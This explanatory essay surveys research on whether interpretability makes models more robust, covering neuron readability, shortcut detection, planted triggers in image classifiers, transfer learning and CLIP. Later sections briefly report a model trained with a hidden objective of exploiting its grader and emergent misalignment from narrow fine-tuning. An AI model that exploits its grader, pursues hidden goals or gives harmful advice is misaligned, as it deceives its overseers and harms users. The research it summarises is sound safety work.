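These trade-offs would be harder to justify if ordinary networks were already readable, but until recently the evidence suggested that they were not. In 2023 Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well people could interpret them, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the first one's activity into patterns that are easier to interpret. That takes extra computing, and the patterns only approximate the original activity.

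Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activity gets. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages.

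He also found that better design can make a network easier to interpret without a trade-off. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, were easy to interpret. After architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, 99% to 100% were, though the model's size and training data stayed the same. If that holds widely, some of the supposed conflict between capability and interpretability was a side effect of poor architecture.

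Neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts partly because researchers looked mainly at what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely both in questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in questions about the fourth Gospel, two topics that otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

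Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons are good enough to make predictions. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Using only a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the alternatives were random passages, which are much easier to rule out than closely related ones. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with a simulation based on its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

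They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the layers they studied raised the loss by only 2.9%. A person who wants to know why the network produced a token could therefore ignore most of its neurons, which would make the network less work to study.

A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, shows why this may not be enough. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one description per second, a person would need more than three days to read about the neurons behind a single token. The number also rises with size in the other three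 families of dense models, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them.

These results are compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because a network can have readable neurons and still use too many of them for a person to follow. Lipton made the same point about linear models with thousands of features. But many questions don't require reading every neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons to detect harmful text, with no further training or labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task.

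Cammarata hopes that AI agents will provide a fuller account of an output by studying neurons and circuits at a scale that people cannot manage. Computing would replace much of the human labour, but people would then be reading another model's summary, which is itself a post-hoc explanation and needs checking against the network.

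## Whether reading a model helps to make it robust

Reading a model does not change its predictions. For reading to make a model more robust, four things have to happen:

1. Reading the model exposes a rule that it relies on.
2. A person recognises the rule as a shortcut.
3. Someone repairs the model.
4. The repaired model performs better under distribution shift.

If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole process succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Most experiments test one or two steps, so a good result does not show that the other steps would succeed.

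### The pneumonia case

The best-known example of the process is the pneumonia model. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

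A less accurate system that learned if-then rules found that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. Caruana recalls that the team asked doctors about this at its next meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The danger was that a hospital would use the predictions to send such patients home.

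The team could have repaired the neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthma patients. It rejected them because nobody could tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have rated pregnancy as protective. The team preferred logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but stored it in a single weight that anyone could set to zero or make positive.

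Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It had a curve for each of 46 features and a heat map for each of ten pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The original team had not known about the patterns other than asthma, because the rule system had not found them.

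A black box trained on the same data would probably have learned all of these patterns, since they help to predict who dies, but its test score would not have revealed them. A developer could train a readable model only to examine the data, and still use a black box for the predictions. The rule system was used in roughly this way in the 1990s, but it missed several patterns that could have put patients at risk, and the additive model was a better guide to the data. The additive model could also have made the predictions with no loss of accuracy, since its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest.

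To repair the additive model, an expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data would not solve the problem. Other recorded features, such as wheezing, which is common in people with asthma, would probably take over its effect. If asthma stays in the data during training, its own curve absorbs most of the effect, and the expert can then remove it by editing that curve.

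Recognising the pattern as a problem required knowing the model's purpose. An insurer who wants to predict deaths under the usual treatment should leave the asthma curve alone. Other patterns are harder to judge, such as the jumps in predicted risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they allow that such details could also be artefacts of training. Experts can think of a reason for almost any curve, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that they have understood it.

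The study did not test whether a repaired model predicts better for asthma patients who do not get intensive care. The test records reflected the same treatment as the training records, so the repair would probably have lowered the measured accuracy, and doctors cannot ethically withhold treatment to collect better data. How far to raise the redrawn curve is therefore a matter of judgement. The case is still good evidence that reading a model can expose a dangerous pattern that ordinary testing would miss.

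### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

An image classifier has no labelled parts like the pneumonia model's "asthma" curve, so developers usually look for shortcuts with post-hoc explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and required its prediction to change for more than 85% of them.

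The researchers tested saliency maps, concept scores and training-point rankings. Concept scores measure how much the output depends on a concept the user has chosen, and training-point rankings list the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the researchers knew which shortcut to look for, the maps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes, but worked poorly on the blur. When they examined only images without the shortcut, none of the methods reliably revealed a problem. The second test is demanding, because a developer who browsed her training images might well notice the tags.

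The saliency maps also gave false alarms. The researchers compared them with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for models that relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for models that ignored it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the model was using it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These were the median answers for a model that relied on a shortcut:

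| Explanation shown | No warning about shortcuts | Warning about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but a neutral rating would not stop a company from releasing the model. People who saw training images also gave a sound model a 3, so their caution did not distinguish good models from bad ones. Only the group given both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the faulty model, and those scores cover only concepts that someone has thought to check.

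*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, is more optimistic. It compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some kinds of explanation may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. Both papers could be right, since an explanation can contain a trace of the shortcut that people fail to notice.

### Planted faults

A method that explains a model's response to existing images cannot reveal a fault that none of those images triggers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore also tested methods that generate new images. They planted twelve faults in an image classifier by altering a small part of its training data. A smiley-face patch made the classifier label an image "bullfrog" 96% of the time, and a fork anywhere in the image made it choose the label "cicada" 31% of the time.

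They first gave sixteen saliency methods images in which the triggering patch was visible. Most struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector. The researchers then used nine methods that generate images to push the classifier towards the wrong answer, hoping the trigger would appear in them. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50% on average. None worked for faults triggered by the visual style of a whole image.

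Finding a real fault could be harder still, because a developer has no list of eight options to choose from and, as Casper and colleagues note, planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations. However, these experiments tested the tools of 2022 and 2023 on image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about later tools for language models.

Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment came closer to current practice. Four teams searched a language model for a planted flaw. The model had learned to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered this hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

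The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. The experiment does show that people can find a fault that nobody has described to them, at least when they know there is one. It did not test whether they could repair the fault.

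### Removing a shortcut from inside a network

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested the later steps. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, labelled 61.9% of the test biographies correctly, but only 24.4% in the group where it did worst.

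Their method, called SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Split the network's activity into features with sparse autoencoders, and find the features that most affect the classifier's loss.
2. Read passages that strongly activate each of these features, and judge whether it is relevant to the person's profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

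Switching off every feature in turn to measure its effect would take too long, so the method estimates the effect from the slope of the loss:

change in loss ≈ −a × (slope of the loss with respect to a)

where a is the feature's activity. If a is 2 and the slope is −0.3, switching the feature off would raise the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier relies on it. Because the slope can change along the way, Marks and colleagues combined slopes from ten points between zero and the feature's actual value.

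They found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women. Removing the 55 raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 24.4% to 76.0%, and further training raised it to 89.0%. When they tried the same with individual neurons instead of autoencoder features, they could interpret almost none and abandoned the attempt.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test with two larger models from Google's Gemma family. Their results for the worst group, in percent, were:

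| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| Classifier using a list of concepts | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Classifier using a few autoencoder features | 70.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

With retraining, SHIFT does about as well as training on balanced data, which a developer may not have. This is strong evidence that someone who has found a shortcut in a network can remove it and get a more robust classifier. In the Gemma models, however, deleting features without retraining left the worst group far behind. SHIFT's advantage over simpler methods also shrank as the models grew and disappeared in the largest one, perhaps because better pretraining had already separated profession from gender.

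The experiment is much weaker evidence that people can recognise a shortcut they don't already know about. SHIFT does not require anyone to name the shortcut in advance, but the researchers who judged the features had built the task around gender. Yin and colleagues looked specifically for features related to gender.

A language model can also judge the features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) tested this with many autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. Their scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81, so the judge only moderately changed which autoencoders did best. But the procedure had already selected the features using information about the shortcut, and a developer facing an unknown shortcut would not have that information.

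The computing time needed to find influential features is falling. Yin and colleagues replaced the search with a regression that predicts the label from all the features and penalises large weights, so most weights become zero. On the largest model, the regression took 107 seconds instead of 908, with similar accuracy. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting the features.

### Whether readable features generalise better

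Readable features might also make a classifier more robust without anyone repairing it. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input.

They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a Gemma model, then tested them on requests from other datasets, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get around a model's safeguards). Ordinary linear probes, which use all the activity at one layer, were almost perfect even on these new requests. Probes that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on requests similar to the training data but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half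 the gap.

Readability may not have caused the failure. Linear probes also did worse on the new requests when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information the task needed, so a more faithful one might do better.

The readable features did help the team check the data. They showed that harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. The ordinary probes therefore benefited from data that the readable ones had helped to clean, much as reading models had helped Rudin's team improve its data on New York's electrical grid.

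Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the formatting differences without autoencoders, given more time. Another group similarly reports in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that autoencoders repeatedly gave promising results, but the advantage disappeared whenever the group found a strong simple method for comparison.

The forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* concludes more broadly that most goals of interpretability research on deep networks are probably easier to reach by other means. Its author notes that researchers have automatically labelled the neurons of vision systems, but this has not changed how anyone makes such systems robust. Barez and colleagues are less dismissive, but they too consider it unclear whether current methods for analysing networks can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle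 poorly.

Some of the gains from analysing a network's internals do not require a human reader. *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for the parts of a network responsible for recognising a concept, and drops any part whose inclusion changes when the dataset changes slightly. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find difficult, the remaining circuits were 94% accurate and the full network was 7% accurate. These figures are not directly comparable if each circuit only has to recognise one class, since the full network must choose among many. But they suggest that unstable parts often encode shortcuts, and that a program can remove them without anyone understanding what they do.

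### How simple models can be fooled

Robustness can also mean that a model withstands deliberate changes to its inputs, and here even a very simple model can be fragile. If someone can change every feature of a linear model by up to ε, the score can move by as much as

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With many features, changes that are individually tiny can add up to a large one.

Suppose a lender has 900 minor features. Each averages +0.1 for borrowers who repay and −0.1 for those who default, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature predicts repayment barely better than chance. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033, so its expected value for borrowers who repay is three standard deviations above zero. A linear model that approves everyone with a positive average is right 99.9% of the time. If defaulters raise each feature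 by 0.2, their average becomes +0.1, and the model approves 99.9% of them.

A single small change can fool a decision tree. If the tree requires an income of $40,000 for approval, an applicant who earns $39,990 can be approved by reporting $10 more. An attacker can find the smallest change that gets an applicant approved by calculating how far each feature would have to move to reach each approving leaf, then choosing the nearest leaf. This takes little time even for a large tree, whereas the same problem is intractable for neural networks in the worst case.

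Keeping a model opaque gives limited protection, because attackers can fool neural networks with approximate methods. Readability also helps the defender, since the lender can use the same calculation to find applicants close to a threshold and ask them for better evidence of their income. Simple models can also have trouble with ordinary distribution shift. Billa and colleagues found that single trees fell in their rankings under such shift.

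### When robustness makes a model more readable

If readable models turn out to be more robust, the reason may be how they were trained rather than that people can read them. Training a model to withstand altered inputs can make it more readable as a side effect. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues showed this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), which also contains the mathematical example behind the lender's 900 features.

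Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training cases. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after someone has made the worst permitted change to each case:

average over cases of [ largest loss(x + δ) with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Suppose the lender also has one strong feature, which equals +1 or −1 and is right 95% of the time. A change of 0.2 cannot reverse its sign, so adversarial training with ε = 0.2 would favour it over the 900 minor features, which an attacker can alter enough to mislead the model. The resulting model is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, and anyone can read it, but it is about five percentage points less accurate on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable in their example, where any model with an accuracy of 99% on unaltered inputs gets at most 19% right under attack.

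They found a similar effect in image classifiers. For each pixel, they calculated how strongly a small change would affect the loss. The resulting pictures looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for networks with adversarial training they showed outlines and other recognisable parts of the object, although the training did not require this. A likely explanation is that these networks cannot rely on patterns too faint for people to see, because the changes permitted in training would erase them.

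A study that found readable networks to be more robust would therefore have to rule out adversarial training as the cause of both qualities. A network that withstands small changes to pixels also may not cope with distribution shift. The hospital tag in the X-ray experiment was large and easy to see, so a network could rely on it heavily and still pass a test with slightly altered pixels.

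## Whether transfer learning gives robustness without explanation

If people want to read models because models fail in new conditions, a better remedy might be a model that copes with new conditions unaided. Lipton observes that people generalise far better than models do, carrying their skills into unfamiliar situations. Patients do not ask to examine a doctor's brain when she moves to another hospital, because they expect her competence to move with her. The argument for transfer learning is that models could earn the same confidence:

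1. People want explanations mainly because models fail when conditions change.
2. A model that carried its knowledge over as people do would not fail in this way.
3. Transfer learning can produce such a model.

If all three statements were true, most of the demand for explanations would disappear, and it would hardly matter that people are bad at spotting shortcuts by inspection. Most of the research concerns the third statement.

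### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In transfer learning, a developer first pretrains a neural network on a large and varied dataset. The pretraining task usually needs no expert labels: a language model predicts the next token of ordinary text, and an image model might match pictures with their captions. To do this well, the network has to compute features that are useful for many purposes, such as whether a picture contains fur or wheels.

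The developer then adapts the network to a narrower task, which is called fine-tuning:

1. Keep the pretrained weights, but replace the last layer, which turns features into predictions, with a new one.
2. Collect a smaller set of labelled cases from the task of interest.
3. Train on those cases, adjusting either all the weights or only those of the last layer.

Adjusting only the last layer also goes by the name of linear probing.

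Broad data could weaken shortcuts by making them cause more errors in training. The classifier that labels every orange object a basketball is never wrong about those objects if all 100 in its training photographs are basketballs. A broader collection might contain 10,000 orange objects, including pumpkins and traffic cones, of which only 500 are basketballs. The colour rule would then mislabel 95% of the orange objects, so training would push the network towards features such as shape. A shortcut that also holds throughout the broad data would survive.

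### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

A model that does better under distribution shift may simply be better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two. They evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in 213 test conditions. One of these was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. When Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on the ordinary test against accuracy on the new photographs, the standard models lay almost exactly on one curve. A model's effective robustness is its height above that curve:

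ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the model's ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy under shift, and β is the curve fitted to standard models.

The curve is a straight line if one plots the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer instead of the accuracy. In the simplest case, the shift multiplies the odds by a fixed number, say 0.57. A standard model with 75% accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which fall to 1.71 to 1, an accuracy of 63%. A standard model with 85% accuracy falls to 76%. The second model is 13 points more accurate under shift, but neither has any effective robustness. A model that fell from 75% to only 69% would have an effective robustness of 69 − 63 = 6 points.

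Effective robustness helps show whether a training method changes how models cope with distribution shift or just makes them more accurate in general. It is not a good guide to which model to use. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 75% under shift with one whose accuracy drops from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, but the second is more accurate both with and without the shift.

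Most of the methods that Taori and colleagues examined, including many designed for robustness, gave no effective robustness on photographs without artificial alterations. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, but this didn't help reliably. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images, one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on such tests and the other had −0.23 points.

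### The early case for transfer

At the time, some researchers thought that pretraining merely saved time, since a network trained from scratch for long enough could often match a pretrained one. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that this was true of ordinary accuracy but not of robustness. With adversarial training on a ten-class task, pretraining on a different dataset raised accuracy on deliberately altered images from 45.8% to 57.4%, while accuracy on unaltered ones stayed at about 87%. In a quick check with smaller networks, removing classes related to the task from the pretraining data lowered accuracy by only about one point, so the networks were not only recognising objects they had seen before.

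However, pretraining on unaltered images did not provide substantial robustness, so the pretraining had to be adversarial too. The experiment shows that robustness can carry over from one dataset to another, but it does not show that broad data are enough to create it.

The results for language were more favourable. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested models on seven datasets with changes in topic, style or vocabulary. One pretrained model learned from telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 81.4% of the time on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On a different task, the performance of an older kind of network fell by over 35% when the data changed, while that of a pretrained one improved slightly. Larger models were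 no more robust, but more diverse pretraining data seemed to help.

These results do not extend to every kind of shift. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models on noisy data and found the pretrained ones less robust than the older ones.

The most impressive early result came from CLIP, an image model OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned to match 400 million images with text from the internet. It can classify photographs without fine-tuning by comparing each one with a phrase for every class and choosing the best match. Since it never trained on ImageNet's training set, it should not have learned shortcuts peculiar to it. Across seven natural distribution shifts, CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the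 shifted images by up to 75%.

Part of this advantage may come from how researchers measure it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the usual measure relies on a single test set that is assumed to resemble the training data. ImageNet fits that assumption for models trained on ImageNet, but it is already a shift for CLIP. CLIP's ImageNet score may therefore understate its accuracy on familiar images, in which case the curve would predict too low an accuracy for it under shift and make its advantage look larger than it is.

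### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so its robustness could have had several causes. To separate them, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*) recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one model on the photographs with these captions and another on the same photographs with the usual class labels. The model trained on captions was no more robust than the one trained on labels. They concluded that the diversity of CLIP's images was the main cause of its robustness. Captions had helped only indirectly, by letting developers use images that nobody had sorted into classes.

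Diverse data might teach a network features that work even on unfamiliar kinds of image, or it might be so broad that few kinds of image remain unfamiliar. CLIP's developers had evidence of the second possibility. CLIP read digitally rendered text well, but it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard dataset, fewer than a logistic regression on the raw pixels. The developers found almost no images resembling those digits in the pretraining data. They wrote that CLIP did little to address the underlying brittleness of deep learning, and that hoping to make all data familiar was "a naive assumption".

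Two later studies tested how much CLIP's performance depended on training images similar to the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used a test made of sketches. They removed the training images that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet photograph did, 8.3 million of about 200 million, and trained CLIP again. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% that the curve for standard models predicted. Near copies of the test sketches therefore could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

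But even without the sketches of dogs that resemble the test sketches, a model can learn what drawings look like from the many other drawings that remain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that around 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images remained in a training set from the earlier study. The researchers therefore built a classifier to separate such images from photographs, and trained CLIP models on 57 million images with different mixtures of the two. They also removed misplaced images from the tests.

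| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million drawings and similar images | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the original collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on drawings when its training data contained none. This is strong evidence that much of its apparent ability to generalise came from training on images like those it was tested on. The models in this experiment were much smaller than today's, but the relative loss in accuracy hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images.

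Some of the benefit of transfer remained. The model trained only on photographs was as robust as ordinary CLIP models when the shift was to other collections of photographs. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. A developer who knows what conditions to expect can therefore prepare a pretrained model for them with relatively few examples. But the argument for transfer holds only if models also cope with conditions that nobody prepared them for.

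### How fine-tuning can undo the benefit

Most users want more accuracy on their own task than a general model provides, so they fine-tune it. When CLIP's developers fitted a new last layer to ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly, and most of the model's effective robustness disappeared.

Adjusting all the weights can do more damage. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared methods on ten datasets with distribution shifts:

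| Weights adjusted | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 83% | 66% |
| All layers | 85% | 59% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | about 86% | about 69% |

For example, suppose a pretrained network has a feature that adds an applicant's salary s and self-employment income e, and that the right credit limit equals this sum. The new last layer multiplies the feature by a number v, which starts at zero. The borrowers in the lender's own records all have salaries and none are self-employed, so e is zero for all of them.

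If the lender trains only the last layer, v becomes 1 and the model computes s + e, which is right for everyone. If it trains all the weights, training also changes the weight on s, because that reduces the error too. It never changes the weight on e, which multiplies zero in every case. With very small training steps, the result is

0.79 × (1.27s + e) ≈ s + 0.79e

This is still right for every borrower in the lender's records, so its test cases would reveal no error. But it gives self-employed applicants about a fifth too little.

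The remedy in the last row of the table works because v is already close to 1 when the other weights start training. Little error remains to correct, so the pretrained feature hardly changes. Kumar and colleagues confirmed that features in real networks changed 10 to 100 times less with this method. The advantage depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. Otherwise, adjusting all the weights could work better than adjusting only the last layer.

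### Shortcuts that come with the pretrained model

A pretrained model's faults can survive fine-tuning along with its useful features, because fine-tuning cannot correct faults that the new data never trigger. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, trained a network on pictures of dogs and cats in which only the dogs appeared with people, then fine-tuned it on pictures without people. The network remained highly sensitive to the presence of people when deciding between dog and cat, even when fine-tuning adjusted every layer.

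In another experiment, the original data contained mostly old men and young women, and the network learned to use gender to judge age. Fine-tuning the last layer on equal numbers of young and old men and women did not remove the bias.

Salman and colleagues strengthened those biases on purpose, but also found some that already existed in ImageNet. A network pretrained on ImageNet associates a yellow circle with tennis balls. They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes of small images don't include tennis balls, and pasted yellow circles onto the test images. The circles skewed the predictions of the fine-tuned network but not those of a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

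A developer who knows about a bias may be able to remove it. When the researchers planted a yellow square in the original data as a shortcut, they could correct the bias by adding the square evenly to all classes in the new data, but this worked fully only if they adjusted every layer. Kumar and colleagues had found that adjusting every layer from the start can distort useful features, while training only the last layer preserves them. The developer therefore has to judge which pretrained features to keep.

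A developer who adapts a pretrained model won't find the shortcuts it inherited by studying her own data carefully, because they came from data that someone else collected and may not have published. Transfer learning can reduce the number of shortcuts a model relies on, but it makes the remaining ones harder to trace. To find them, the developer needs tests for the particular shortcuts she suspects or some way of inspecting the model.

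### Evidence from 2026

Much of this research used older models, which learned from far less data than newer ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) states that large-scale pretraining has generally made language models more robust than earlier designs, but that they remain vulnerable to many shifts that occur in real use, such as very long inputs and conversations with many turns.

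*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained models for tabular data, including several versions of TabPFN. One task was to predict who votes in the American South using data from other regions. Another was to predict high levels of lead in children's blood for households at a different poverty level from those in the training data. AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 under distribution shift. Models that did better on ordinary tests generally did better under shift too, but none consistently did better under shift than its ordinary test results would predict.

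A lender might still prefer these models, since it cares about accuracy after the shift and some of the losses were tiny. But the results show no sign that pretraining on tables brings effective robustness. The evidence is limited to three datasets, and the study reports no results for older models on the same tasks.

More specialised pretraining does not guarantee robustness either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares networks pretrained on satellite images with general-purpose ones. The satellite models were no more accurate on degraded test images, and they were more overconfident in all 15 combinations of degradation type and severity. A user is less likely to notice that a model has stopped working if its confidence stays high. The two groups also differed in size and design, so their pretraining data may not be the cause of these results.

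For models that analyse tissue samples, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) finds only a weak correlation between size and robustness. The diversity of the pretraining data and the network design seemed to matter more. This agrees with the earlier findings on images and language, and suggests that increasing size alone will not make models robust.

Tests that resemble the training data also remain a problem. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that the original LIBERO benchmark tested robots in conditions very similar to their training. Its replacement changes the conditions, sometimes in the middle of a task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when its goals or its way of interacting with users change. Broader pretraining data makes it harder to construct a test that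 is certainly new.

### When narrow training has broad effects

A model can also carry over too much. In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

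The training examples fit a narrow rule, such as "recommend risky investments", but they also fit a broad one, such as "give harmful advice". A model that follows the broad rule has generalised in a way that people would recognise, which is the kind of generalisation the argument for transfer relies on. But the developer wanted the effect to stay within finance, or did not want it at all, so better generalisation does not guarantee good behaviour.

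Analyzing the network's internals helped to repair the damaged model. The researchers had extracted a direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponds to honesty. When they pushed the damaged model's activity in that direction, its honesty score rose above its level before the damage, to between 74.6% and 79.4% depending on the method. The model had evidently kept a usable representation of honesty. The rate of misaligned answers also fell, but only to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so restoring honesty did not undo all the harm.

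Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the damage is uneven across questions. They could partly predict how misaligned the model's answers would be after fine-tuning, using only its internal activity on each question beforehand. Fine-tuning also changed this activity in similar ways on the training examples and on the unrelated questions, which begins to explain how narrow training affects other answers. A developer might use such predictions to decide where to test. But anyone who asked the right questions could have found the misaligned answers without looking inside the model.

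### Relying on behaviour that nobody has tested

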